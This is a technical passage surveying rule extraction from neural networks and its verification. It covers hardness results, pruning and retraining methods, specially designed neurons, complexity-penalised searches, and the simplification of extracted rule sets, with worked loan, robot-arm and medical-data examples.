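One rule Thrun proved for his robot arm is short enough for anyone to read: IF the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° AND the third joint's angle is at most 27.3° THEN safe. It covers 17.1% of all joint positions. The method started with ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each of five joints, and showed that eight were unnecessary.

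Thrun's 10,000 rules are proved to match the network on the 84.4% of positions they cover, so nobody has to read them all to check that they do. An operator could restrict the arm to positions covered by a "safe" rule. This would exclude some safe positions, but the operator would never rely on the network's answer in the uncovered 15.6%.

Even so, the proofs apply only to the network, which learned the arm's movements from 8,192 examples and predicts them approximately. If a prediction is slightly off, the real arm could still hit the table in a position that the network classifies as safe.

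Thrun also suggested taking candidate rules from a symbolic learner, such as a decision tree trained on the same data, and using the analysis to check them. This would make unreadable rule sets from other methods more useful, because a program could sort 1,000 rules into proved and unproved, and people could concentrate on the unproved ones.

### How hard the checking can get

Wurm proved that checking whether rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, a measure of its difficulty in the worst case. This applies to propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. He writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun had done so three decades earlier.

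A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the answer is "no" if some input breaks a rule. To prove that such an input exists, it is enough to list which ReLUs are active for it and which of the rule's conditions it meets. Given this list, the problem becomes a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming can quickly determine whether they have a solution. Finding the right list is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units.

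"Complete" means the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Wurm proved this with the same kind of logic puzzle used to show why the smallest rule set is hard to find. He turned the puzzle into a ReLU network whose inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and whose output reaches 1 only if those inputs form a solution.

The rule to check is that the output stays below 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1, which is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking any rule could therefore also quickly recognise any unsolvable puzzle, and no such method is known.

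Wurm's construction needs only one rule, and its antecedent is a box, meaning a range for each input. Proving that a rule holds is difficult because of the network, so a shorter rule set does not remove the difficulty. Checking ten rules takes fewer proofs than checking 1,000, but each proof can still be hard.

The same approach can check statements that compare two inputs, for example that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Wurm treats two copies of the network, one for each applicant, as a single larger network. The statement becomes one rule about that larger network: if the applicants differ only in that the second earns more, and the first is approved, the second is approved too.

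### Contradictions and gaps

Wurm also studied rule sets without reference to a particular network. He calls a set consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. He proved that checking either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking rules against a network.

The result on consistency depends on allowing rule conditions that mix AND, OR and NOT. Contradictions are easy to find in ordinary rules, which join their conditions with AND and give a single class. Two such rules conflict if they have different outputs and their ranges overlap on every variable. A computer can quickly compare every pair in a set of 1,000 rules.

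Gaps remain hard to find even with ordinary rules, because finding one can amount to solving the logic puzzle. A clause such as "A or NOT B or C" fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false, so one ordinary rule can cover exactly the cases in which it fails. With one such rule for each clause, the rules together cover every combination of inputs only if every combination makes some clause fail, which again means that the puzzle has no solution.

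Wurm also proved that if a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network with numeric outputs, the network's output must be constant. Any other such network has a region where its output changes with the input. Wurm showed how to alter the network slightly within such a region without breaking any rule, so the rules cannot fully determine the output.

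The flight rules illustrate the limitation, although they come from a dynamic cell structure, not a ReLU network. A rule that puts cma between 0.346 and 0.409 is compatible with infinitely many functions. Exact rules for ReLU networks avoid the problem by giving the output as a weighted sum of the inputs, a form that Wurm's rules do not allow. The theorem also matters less for classifiers, where only the final class has to be right.

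### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Many instances of a co-NP-complete problem may still be easy. Wurm's proof uses a network built to encode a puzzle, and a network trained on loan data may not resemble it. The result also doesn't establish the size at which checking becomes impractical.

ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, is a standard test for verification software. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU is either active or inactive, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to try. But over a small box of inputs, interval calculations like Thrun's may show that many of the units are always active or always inactive. If only 20 units remained undecided, there would be at most 1,048,576 combinations to try.

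*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (2023) presents a framework that makes model checking easier by reducing the number of states the checker must explore and dividing the inputs into segments. The framework could efficiently analyse the ACAS Xu networks and networks trained on healthcare data. However, the number of segments grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 segments, and doing the same with 20 inputs would give 10^20.

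### Checking a tree instead of a network

Many of these difficulties disappear if the rules come from a decision tree. Each input follows exactly one path, so the rules cover every input and never contradict each other. To check that nobody with debts of $50,000 or more gets a loan, a program looks at the range of debts allowed by each leaf that approves loans. The work grows only in proportion to the number of leaves, and a program can easily check a tree with 10,000 leaves.

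A set of overlapping rules with voting is harder to verify because the program has to check which rules can apply together. Two rule sets with the same number of rules can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, even if neither is readable.

Controllers for machines add another difficulty because each decision affects the next input. Suppose a decision tree controls a robot by choosing an action at each moment. To prove that the robot never hits a wall, a verification program has to follow its movements over many steps. Each leaf has a fixed action, which simplifies the calculations, but after each step the robot may be in the region of any of several leaves. With 50 leaves and five steps, there are up to 50^5, or 312.5 million, sequences to consider. Most of these are usually impossible, but unnecessary leaves can still make the proof much longer.

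The same problem is worse for a ReLU network, which may have a different weighted sum for each of a huge number of regions. This is a good reason to extract a tree from a trained controller and let the tree control the machine, provided it performs well enough. If the network stays in control, the proof about the tree has the same weakness as the proof about the bank's rules, because it does not cover cases where the tree and the network would act differently.

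### Checking the network directly

Verifiers can also check the network directly, without extracting rules. A requirement such as "IF debt ≥ $50,000 THEN refuse" is itself a rule, so a program can try to prove that the network obeys it. The University of York's guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, explains that such tools typically accept a query about inputs and outputs and return a counterexample if the network fails it.

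Extracting rules first usually makes a proof about the network longer. A proof about the rules applies to the network only if the network obeys the rules used in the proof and those rules cover every input the requirement applies to. With 1,000 rules, showing this may take up to 1,000 proofs about the network, while proving the requirement directly would take one. Each of the 1,000 may be easier because it covers a smaller box of inputs, but a verifier that works directly on the network can also divide the inputs into boxes if that helps, and those boxes don't need to be readable.

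The international standard on formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) reflects this preference. Its section on applicable methods covers solvers, abstract interpretation (calculating with ranges or other approximations of many inputs at once), reachability analysis and model checking, but not rule extraction.

Direct verification also has limits. ILS Stuttgart's *Neural Networks Verification using Formal Methods* still describes scaling to large and complex models as a challenge, because the number of states explodes and activation functions are nonlinear. For some networks, the requirement is also hard to write down. A verifier cannot process "IF the image shows a pedestrian THEN brake" as it stands, because nobody has a formula that identifies every image of a pedestrian from its pixel values.

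Rules can help people choose what to verify. The York guidance describes finding clusters of inputs with the same label, then proving that the network gives that label to every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre. Each of these "safe regions" is in effect an extracted rule that has been proved. Other tools fit a decision tree to the activations in one layer, test the resulting rules on held-out data, and pass the promising ones to a formal verifier.

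A verifier checks only the properties that someone thought to specify. If a bank's network refuses applicants with odd house numbers, a proof about debts will not reveal it, and few people would think to specify a requirement about house numbers. Someone reading the extracted rules would see the fault at once on reaching that rule, but might never reach it if it were rule 612 of 1,000.

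## Getting fewer rules from the network in the first place

Researchers have tried to get shorter rule sets by simplifying the network before extraction and by biasing the search toward short rules. A 2026 system with redesigned neurons produced 24 to 46 rules on MAGIC, the gamma-ray task on which ECLAIRE produced 396. These methods usually lose some accuracy or fidelity, and they often require retraining or replacing the network.

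### Removing inputs from one neuron

Take a neuron with ten yes/no inputs and a threshold of 5. Input A has a weight of 4, B and C have weights of 3, and the other seven have weights of 0.3 each. Subset search has up to 1,024 sets of inputs to consider, and it returns 40 rules:

- three rules that combine two of A, B and C
- 35 rules that combine A with four of the seven light inputs
- two rules that combine B or C with all seven light inputs

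These rules contain 197 conditions, and none of them is redundant. Removing the seven light links leaves only eight sets to consider. This produces just the first three rules, with six conditions in total, or the single M-of-N rule "at least 2 of {A, B, C}".

The shorter list describes a different function, since the pruned neuron disagrees with the original on 66 of the 1,024 possible inputs (6.4%), mostly cases where A is on along with four or more light inputs. Network pruning can therefore produce fewer rules than the original neuron requires, but only by changing what the neuron does. If the light weights had been 0.1 instead of 0.3, they could never have switched the neuron on or off, and removing them would have shortened the search without changing any output.

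### Setiono's method

The best-known way to find removable links comes from Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule: A Connectionist Approach to Data Mining*, give a detailed account of the same steps. (Kodavanti and colleagues' 2026 system shares the name but works differently.) The method applies to networks with one hidden layer:

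1. Train the network with a penalty on its weights.
2. Remove weak links and retrain. Repeat until accuracy falls below a chosen level.
3. Sort each hidden unit's activations into a few groups, and replace every activation with its group's average. If this makes the network less accurate than required, use narrower groups.
4. List the network's output for every combination of these averages and turn the list into rules. Then find the inputs that produce each average, and substitute them into the rules.
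5. If a hidden unit still has too many inputs for step 4, split it.

The penalty in step 1 has two terms for each weight w: ε₁βw²/(1 + βw²) and ε₂w², where ε₁, ε₂ and β are positive constants. Setiono, in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, explains that the first term discourages unnecessary connections and the second keeps weights from growing too large. With β = 10, the fraction in the first term is 0.09 for a weight of 0.1, 0.91 for a weight of 1 and 0.996 for a weight of 5. Because the fraction is almost constant for weights of 1 or more, the first term is much smaller for one weight of 5 than for five weights of 1. Training therefore tends to keep large weights on a few links and shrink the others towards zero.

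Step 2 needs a test for whether a link is weak enough to remove. Suppose a link with weight w runs from a yes/no input to a hidden unit, and a link with weight v runs from there to an output unit. Removing the first link changes the hidden unit's activation by at most |w|, and the output unit's total by at most |vw|. The output unit's activation function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the output changes by at most |vw|/4. If |vw| is at most 0.4, this change is at most 0.1. The link can then be removed if the output is within 0.35 of its target of 0 or 1, because a change of 0.1 cannot move the output past 0.5.

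This guarantee covers only one link at a time. Removing several links can still cause a wrong answer, which is one reason to retrain. When no link passes the test, the method removes the one with the smallest |vw| anyway and checks whether retraining can restore the network's accuracy.

Lu and colleagues tried the method on artificial records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. In one task, a person belongs to group A if any of these holds:

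- they are under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000
- they are 40 to 59 and earn 75,000 to 125,000
- they are 60 or over and earn 25,000 to 75,000

Dividing the attributes into ranges produced 86 yes/no inputs. Pruning cut the network from 386 links to 17. (The original number should be 356, given 87 inputs including the bias, four hidden units and two outputs.) Seven inputs and three hidden units remained. No hidden unit had more than five inputs, so each had at most 32 input patterns to examine. The hidden units' activations fell into three, two and three groups respectively, which made 18 combinations in step 4.

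The result was four rules and a default, while C4.5rules, a program that turns C4.5's trees into rules, produced 18. One of the four is still redundant as printed. It covers people up to 40 who earn less than 100,000 and receive no commission. But in these data only people who earn at least 75,000 receive no commission, and another rule already covers everyone under 40 who earns between 50,000 and 100,000.

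Lu and colleagues kept pruning as long as accuracy on the training data stayed above 90%, and they note that the networks were more accurate before pruning. A higher threshold would leave more links in the network and might produce more complicated rules. Across eight tasks, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four, by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. On one of the harder tasks, the method produced five rules for group A, while C4.5rules produced ten. On 10,000 test records, two of the five were always right, but the other three were right for only 78% to 92% of the people they covered.

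The last step, splitting a hidden unit, breaks a large search into smaller ones. Suppose a unit keeps 12 inputs, which have 4,096 possible patterns, and its activations fall into three groups. The method builds a small network with these 12 inputs, a new hidden layer and one output for each group, then trains and prunes it. If the new layer ends up with three units of four inputs each, the method has to examine only 48 patterns. But the split adds a layer whose rules have to be merged with the rest, which can increase the number of rules again. Lu and colleagues seldom needed this step. They give a genetics task with 60 attributes as an example of when it was needed. Setiono tested the full method on data from molecular biology and signal processing and describes the resulting rule sets as "reasonably compact".

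The method requires the training data and the freedom to retrain the network. It also takes time. Lu and colleagues concede that their system was slower than C4.5, even with a faster training algorithm.

### Retraining deep networks

DeepRED found the smallest possible rule set for parity in a network that Zilke built by hand with very few connections. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) could not repeat this with fully connected networks that had learned parity from examples, so they looked for ways to make trained deep networks more like the hand-built one.

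The first technique removes connections one at a time, starting where it has removed few neighbouring connections, so that no unit stays connected to most of the next layer. After each removal, the algorithm retrains the network. If accuracy recovers to within one percentage point of the original, the connection stays out. Otherwise, the algorithm restores it and doesn't try removing it again.

The second technique, polarisation, pushes the activations of hidden units towards the ends of their range, −1 and 1. It adds a penalty when a unit's average distance from zero differs from 0.99, and raises the penalty in steps until accuracy falls. A unit that is always near −1 or 1 can be described with a single threshold, such as h > 0, while a unit with activations all over the range may need several, and DeepRED has to extract rules for each one separately.

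González and colleagues tested both on 20 logical functions with six to 14 inputs. They trained networks with three hidden layers until the networks computed the functions perfectly, then extracted rules with a version of DeepRED that also prunes rules between steps. One of the functions needs just two rules:

- IF x1 AND x3 AND x5 THEN 1
- IF x2 AND NOT x0 AND NOT x3 AND NOT x4 AND NOT x5 THEN 1

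DeepRED extracted 17 rules with 43 conditions from the original network, counting all layers. Explaining a single condition on one hidden unit took five rules and 16 conditions. After polarisation and pruning, DeepRED extracted ten rules with 16 conditions, and no hidden unit's rule had more than two conditions on the inputs.

Both models compute the function correctly, but substituting through the layers of the first gives five different rules about the inputs, while the second gives exactly the two above. In this example, retraining removed avoidable size without changing the function, whereas pruning the ten-input neuron changed the function and reduced the forced size.

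Pruning and polarising interfere with each other. Pruning removed a large share of the connections, but the remaining units had to handle more of the computation, and their activations spread across the range. When González and colleagues then allowed only one threshold per unit, accuracy fell sharply. Polarising first avoided this, but far fewer connections could then be pruned. The extracted rules between layers were still not significantly more complex, so using both techniques seems better.

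Pruning also helped the rules generalise. When DeepRED had only a quarter of the input combinations, its rules from pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5's on the remaining combinations for 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, the rules were not significantly better than C4.5's.

Parity, the original motivation, remained unsolved, as none of the variants got more than about half the answers right on unseen inputs. On three of the functions, including parity, at least one run exceeded its limits of 24 hours and 5,000 megabytes or produced no usable model.

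Retraining also takes a lot of computation. A network for 14 inputs in these experiments had 846 connections (not counting biases), and the pruning algorithm tries removing each one, with training in blocks of 1,000 passes through the data. That is feasible for a network this small but would be very slow for one with a million connections. The tests also used noise-free functions with known answers, so they don't show how much accuracy a network would lose from the same treatment on data such as medical records.

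### Neurons designed for extraction

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the neurons instead of removing connections. The main aim was to run networks on small, low-power chips, but the design also produces short rule sets.

A ReLU has a fixed shape with one bend, whereas each neuron in Bern2Edge learns its own curve. It first rescales its weighted sum to a number t between 0 and 1. The output is a Bernstein polynomial, which mixes a few learned coefficients in proportions that depend on t. With four coefficients, c₀ to c₃, the formula is:

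c₀(1 − t)³ + 3c₁t(1 − t)² + 3c₂t²(1 − t) + c₃t³

If the coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 0, this simplifies to 3t(1 − t), a curve that rises to 0.75 at t = 0.5 and falls back to 0. The turning point can be calculated from the coefficients without any data. Bern2Edge cuts each curve at its turning points, at the points where it starts to bend the other way, and at regular intervals.

These cuts define the conditions used in the rules. Suppose t = 0 and t = 1 correspond to weighted sums of −2 and 6. The cut at t = 0.5 gives two possible conditions, a sum between −2 and 2 or a sum between 2 and 6. Each condition describes a slanted band in the input space, so rules built from these conditions are oblique. Bern2Edge takes bands only from the first hidden layer, where the sums are computed directly from the inputs, and combines a few of them into candidate rules. Each candidate outputs the network's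 most common prediction for the training examples it covers.

The algorithm then picks rules one by one. A candidate's score is the number of examples it newly covers, minus a penalty for each example that the chosen rules already cover. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 if the chosen rules give that example the same output as the candidate, and 0.1 if they give it a different one. A candidate that covers 200 new examples, 100 already covered with the same output and 20 already covered with a different output scores 200 − 50 − 2 = 148. Lowering the first penalty to 0.1 raises the score to 188, so the algorithm picks more overlapping rules.

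The table shows the results on MAGIC with both settings. Gamal El-Din and colleagues trained some networks from scratch and others by distillation, which here means training a new network to imitate an existing ReLU network.

| Bernstein network | Overlap penalty | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.1 | 46 | 1.84 | 84.2% | 91.8% |
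| Trained from scratch | 0.5 | 24 | 1.81 | 82.9% | 94.3% |
| Distilled | 0.1 | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Distilled | 0.5 | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

ECLAIRE's rules were 84.6% accurate, and Bern2Edge came close to that accuracy with about a ninth as many rules. Gamal El-Din and colleagues attribute the small number of rules to the geometry of the Bernstein curves, because the rule sets were about as small without distillation.

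That comparison rules out distillation as the main cause of the reduction, but it doesn't show that the curves are responsible. The rule form and the selection step also differ from ECLAIRE's, and either could account for much of the reduction. Running the same selection on bands from an ordinary ReLU network, cut at regular intervals, would help check this, but the MAGIC comparison doesn't include that test.

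Bern2Edge's rules are also harder to read individually than ECLAIRE's. A condition in ECLAIRE's rules tests one input, while a condition in Bern2Edge's can test a weighted sum of three, and the inputs have been rescaled. If every input in every condition is counted separately, Bern2Edge's 46 rules contain up to about 250 items, which is still far fewer than the roughly 1,500 conditions in ECLAIRE's 396 rules.

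A small decision tree classifies inputs that match no rule. It has up to four tests on each path, so it can have up to 16 leaves, and the rule counts apparently leave these out. Gamal El-Din and colleagues report coverage for census data, where the rules applied to between 78% and 96% of test cases. One set of 37 rules covered 78.2% of cases, and eight more rules raised this to 91.5%.

Bern2Edge's biggest drawback is that it cannot extract rules from an existing ReLU network, only from a Bernstein network trained in its place. Its fidelity figures therefore measure agreement with the Bernstein network. If a Bernstein network distilled from the original agreed with it on 90% of inputs, and the rules agreed with the Bernstein network on 91.8%, the rules could agree with the original on as few as 81.8%.

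### Penalising complexity in the search

It is also possible to leave the network alone and change how the search chooses between rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, search for the M-of-N rule that best describes a given neuron. For each candidate rule R they calculate

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

and choose the rule with the lowest result. E is the error, the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. C is the complexity, and β sets how much complexity matters.

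The complexity C of an M-of-N rule is based on the number of conditions it has when written as ordinary rules. For example, "at least 3 of 4" becomes four rules with three conditions each, or 12 conditions in total. C is the logarithm of this count divided by the logarithm of the highest count possible for that number of inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Their example is a neuron in a network that recognises items of clothing; its input is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. As β increased, the search returned three different rules. The next table gives their scores for three values of β.

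| Rule | Error | Complexity | Score, β = 0.01 | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 0.025 | 0.486 | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.043 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.181 |
| A single condition | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The longest rule wins when β is below about 0.05, and the single condition wins when it is above about 0.63. (The paper prints these errors with percent signs, as 0.025% and so on, but its other results suggest that they are fractions.)

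The search is fast because it sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and, for each N, considers only rules about the first N, much as Alexander and Mozer did with their templates. A neuron with 128 inputs then has 8,256 nontrivial candidates. If every combination of inputs can occur, these always include the best M-of-N rule, but real inputs are often correlated, and then the search may miss it. In Odense and d'Avila Garcez's comparison, CORELS, a slower program that finds optimal rule lists, was usually only one to three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity. CORELS ran out of memory on a network for recognising promoters in DNA.

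They then applied the search to three networks that classify handwritten digits. All three had two convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, followed by a layer of 128 units and an output layer. One used ReLUs, another used tanh (a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1), and the third learned to reconstruct images before learning to classify them.

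- In the two convolutional layers, the rules were only moderately accurate. Those from the tanh network could become much simpler at little cost. Cutting their complexity from 0.18 to 0.048 raised the error from 6.6% to 8.4%.
- The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe in the ReLU and tanh networks, and even the most complex rules had a high error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many inputs are too weak to earn a place in a rule but matter when they act together, as the seven light inputs do in the ten-input neuron above.
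- In the output layer, short rules worked very well for the ReLU and tanh networks, with an average error of about 1.3% at a complexity of 0.087. For the third network, no rule of any complexity was accurate.

A small penalty made the output-layer rules for a digit network much simpler with little loss of accuracy. With no penalty, the rules had an average complexity of 0.7 and an accuracy of 99.6%, measured against the network's own output units. With β = 0.1, complexity fell to 0.06 and accuracy to 98.7%. The complexity scale is logarithmic, so for a unit with 128 inputs these values correspond to roughly 10^27 and 220 conditions in ordinary rules.

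This method works on an existing network without altering it, but it does not explain the network from end to end. A rule for the output layer might be "IF at least 3 of these 5 hidden units are active THEN the digit is 7", and a reader still has to find out what the five units respond to. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest using other techniques for that, such as highlighting the parts of an image that activate a unit. They also took each layer's inputs from the real network, so errors did not build up across layers as they would in a complete set of rules. They conclude that extracting rules from the inner layers may be impractical, though a more thorough search might do better.

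### Evolving short rule sets

NeuroRule, a genetic algorithm that Kodavanti and colleagues published in 2026, evolves a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations. Random changes to the rule sets include shifting a threshold, dropping a condition and adding a rule. The algorithm rejects changes that make a rule contradict itself or add a redundant condition, such as "age < 20 AND age < 15".

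The basic version scores rule sets only by how often they match the network. Another version also minimises the number of conditions. It favours rule sets that no other rule set beats on both counts, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez combine the two goals into one score. Suppose one rule set matches the network on 96% of cases with 40 conditions, another on 95% with six, and a third on 94% with ten. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so it ranks below the other two. The user can choose a compromise at the end instead of setting a value like β in advance.

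Kodavanti and colleagues tested both versions on three medical data sets. They trained the networks on patients with typical measurements and set aside patients with extreme measurements for a separate test. The table shows average results when typical patients made up 90% of the data. The accuracy figures are for typical patients.

| Data set | Conditions, one goal | Conditions, two goals | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy, one goal | Rules' accuracy, two goals |
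|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 73.3 | 1.9 | 97.9% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| Heart disease | 75.0 | 6.5 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Diabetes | 101.2 | 13.9 | 72.6% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

Kodavanti and colleagues count conditions, not rules, but no rule set can have more rules than conditions, apart from the default. Across all the data splits, the second goal cut the average from between 39 and 197 conditions to between 1.5 and 13.9, so the short rule sets have at most about 14 rules on average. Accuracy hardly suffered and sometimes improved, which suggests that most of the extra conditions were fitting noise. (The accuracies may be slightly too high, because Kodavanti and colleagues seem to have chosen the best rule set from each run by its score on the test cases.)

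The rule sets are small because of the second goal, not the network. EVOTER, the earlier system that NeuroRule builds on, evolves rules directly from the correct labels, and with the same second goal it needed only 3 to 11 conditions. EVOTER's rule sets were smaller than NeuroRule's on two of the three diabetes splits, with 7.5 conditions against 13.9 and 8.0 against 10.1, although Kodavanti and colleagues write that NeuroRule's were consistently smaller.

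A more serious problem is that the published results don't include fidelity on the test cases. NeuroRule evolves rules to match the network, but the tables show how often the rules match the correct labels. On breast cancer patients with extreme measurements, in the split that set aside 20% of the data, the network was right in 75.9% of cases and the short rule sets in 92.5%, so the rules must have disagreed with the network in at least 16.6% of these cases. This disagreement makes the rules a poor guide to what the network does with unusual patients, although Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' higher accuracy as good generalisation.

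Rules that NeuroRule evolved from random inputs, without the original data, were less accurate on typical patients in every test, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. Kodavanti and colleagues think the rules are fitted too much to parts of the input space where the network had few training examples and its outputs are unreliable. They used only the first goal in this experiment, so it's unclear how well short rule sets would do without real data. They also expect problems with noisy or heavily skewed data. Results vary between runs because the search is random.

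The method can work on any existing network that accepts queries, but it reduces fidelity and needs a fair amount of computing, since each run evaluates about 20,000 rule sets. Even short rules may be hard to read, because one condition can multiply a feature by a number, raise it to a power and compare it with another feature.

### Explaining a different network

After pruning, retraining or redesign, the extracted rules describe a different network from the one people wanted explained. If a bank used the original network to refuse loans, rules from a pruned version may give the wrong reasons for those refusals. In the ten-input neuron, the three short rules have 100% fidelity to the pruned neuron but 93.6% to the original, so a paper that reported only the first figure would make the rules look perfect.

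A pruned network can be about as accurate as the original and still make different decisions. Setiono's method stops pruning when accuracy falls too far, but it doesn't check for this. Two networks that each classify 90% of applicants correctly can disagree on as many as 20%. Pruning could also remove the fault an auditor is looking for. Suppose the link from "odd house number" is weak and affects only a few borderline applicants. Removing it would barely change accuracy, but the extracted rules would no longer show that the original network had denied people loans because of their house numbers.

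The usual reply is that the altered network can be used in place of the original, so the rules describe the system that makes the decisions. This works well for Bern2Edge, where the chip runs the altered network or even the rules themselves. On the census data, one such set of rules was 83.1% accurate, compared with 84.3% for the network it came from. The objection doesn't apply to Lu and colleagues either, because they wanted good rules for searching databases and used the network only to find them.

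But the reply doesn't help with decisions the old network has already made, or with a network that belongs to someone else. A bank that is willing to replace its network could also do without one. On MAGIC, the 33 rules that C5.0 learned directly from the correct labels were 81.6% accurate. Bern2Edge's 24 rules reached 82.9%, but their conditions are more complicated and a tree handles the remaining cases. Altering a network is worthwhile only if the altered network or its rules are clearly better than a model that was readable from the start.

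When the original network needs explaining, the altered one can still be useful if its answers stay close enough to the original's. In González and colleagues' experiments, the original networks made no mistakes, so a retrained network that lost at most one percentage point of accuracy also agreed with the original on at least 99% of inputs. Real networks make mistakes, but retraining the pruned network on the original's answers instead of the correct labels, and stopping when agreement falls below 99%, could give the same assurance. Whoever extracts the rules should then also score them against the original network.

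## Removing rules and conditions after extraction

Another approach is to shorten the rule set without changing the network. Lossless reductions keep the output the same for every possible input, so they can't make the rule set smaller than the smallest one that gives those outputs. Lossy reductions can go below that size because they change some outputs, but the rules may then disagree with the network more often. One lossy method cut 12,802 rules to 553, which still matched the network on 99.2% of test cases. On another data set, it removed only 19 of 182 rules, and the remaining rules failed to reproduce almost half of the network's mistakes.

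### Lossless reductions

Suppose an extraction algorithm returns four rules for a loan network, with "refuse" as the default:

1. IF income ≥ $80,000 AND owns a home THEN approve
2. IF income ≥ $80,000 AND does not own a home THEN approve
3. IF income ≥ $80,000 AND years in job ≥ 2 THEN approve
4. IF income < $80,000 AND has a guarantor THEN approve

Merging combines rules that differ in one condition and together cover every possibility for it. Rules 1 and 2 become IF income ≥ $80,000 THEN approve.

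Subsumption removes a rule if another rule with the same output covers all of its cases. The merged rule covers everyone who meets rule 3's conditions, so rule 3 can be removed.

Boolean minimisation looks for the shortest rule set that computes the same function. It includes the first two steps but also finds simplifications that depend on several rules at once. For example, the merged rule already approves everyone who earns $80,000 or more, so rule 4 doesn't need to exclude them and becomes IF has a guarantor THEN approve.

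Two rules remain, each with one condition, and no exact rule set can be smaller. Take one applicant who earns $90,000 and has no guarantor, and another who earns $30,000 and has one. A rule that covered both would also cover someone who earns $30,000 and has no guarantor, but that person does not qualify under the original rules. The two applicants therefore need separate rules, so the forced size is two. Minimisation cannot go below the forced size because it still produces an exact description in the same rule form. For the 21-input majority vote, it would remove none of the 352,716 rules.

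In practice, finding the smallest rule set is so hard that programs often return one that may be larger than necessary. A program also has to account for how numeric conditions are related. If it treats "income ≥ $40,000" and "income ≥ $80,000" as unrelated, it can miss redundant rules because it won't detect that anyone who meets the second condition also meets the first.

Removing a redundant rule can change decisions if the rules vote. Suppose rules 1 and 3 each add 1 to the total for approval, and a refusal rule adds 1.5 to the total for refusal. An applicant who meets the conditions of all three gets the loan by 2 to 1.5. If only the merged rule remains on the approval side, the same applicant is refused by 1.5 to 1.

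### Rules that no training example meets

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracted exact rules from small ReLU networks whose inputs are all categorical, such as a tomato's colour or size. The rules list every case in which the network's output is positive, and all other cases default to negative.

The algorithm must test the features in a fixed order, which makes it much faster to combine the rules of different neurons but makes the rule set larger than necessary. Suppose every red tomato is ripe, and size comes before colour in the order. The algorithm then produces three rules, for small, medium and big red tomatoes, where "IF red THEN ripe" would be enough. Merging such rules could fix this without changing any output. Lal and Mithal leave the problem to future work.

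They shortened their lists differently, by deleting every rule that had no support, meaning no training example met its conditions. (Saito and Nakano had used a similar restriction in 1988. According to Craven, their search considered only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training data.) The table shows the results for networks with just nine hidden neurons. Before the deletions, fidelity was 100% in every case.

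| Data set | All rules | Rules with support | Fidelity on all test cases | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the income data, 96% of the rules applied to no training example. The full list was longer than a list of the 1,793 distinct positive examples in the training data. Most of the rules described what the network would do with input combinations that may hardly ever occur.

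Lal and Mithal conclude that such lists can be "safely pruned". This seems fair for the income data but not for the last two data sets, where pruning removed few rules and hid many of the network's mistakes. The 53.8% for cars corresponds to 7 of 13 mistakes. Every deleted rule classified cars as acceptable, so the default now classifies those cars as unacceptable. In the other six cases, the network wrongly accepted a car but the shortened list indicates that the network rejected it, so anyone using the list to debug the network would miss these mistakes.

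The cars and nursery data contain every possible combination of their features exactly once. Every test case is therefore a combination missing from the training data, and a rule without support may well apply to it. Deleting unsupported rules is much safer if the training data contain nearly every input the network will receive.

### Dropping conditions

Even a rule with support may contain conditions that contribute little. *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1987) describes how to find such conditions in rules taken from a decision tree. The method uses the training examples to shorten individual rules, then refines the rule set as a whole.

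C4.5rules, which works this way, can estimate a rule's error as (misses + 1)/(misses + hits + 2), where hits and misses are the training examples the rule gets right and wrong. The added constants count against rules that cover few examples. Take the rule IF income ≥ $40,000 AND debt < $10,000 AND owns a car THEN approve:

| Version of the rule | Hits | Misses | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
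| All three conditions | 19 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Without "owns a car" | 57 | 3 | 6.5% |
| Without "debt < $10,000" | 70 | 30 | 30.4% |

The condition on the car should go, because the estimated error falls without it. The condition on debt should stay.

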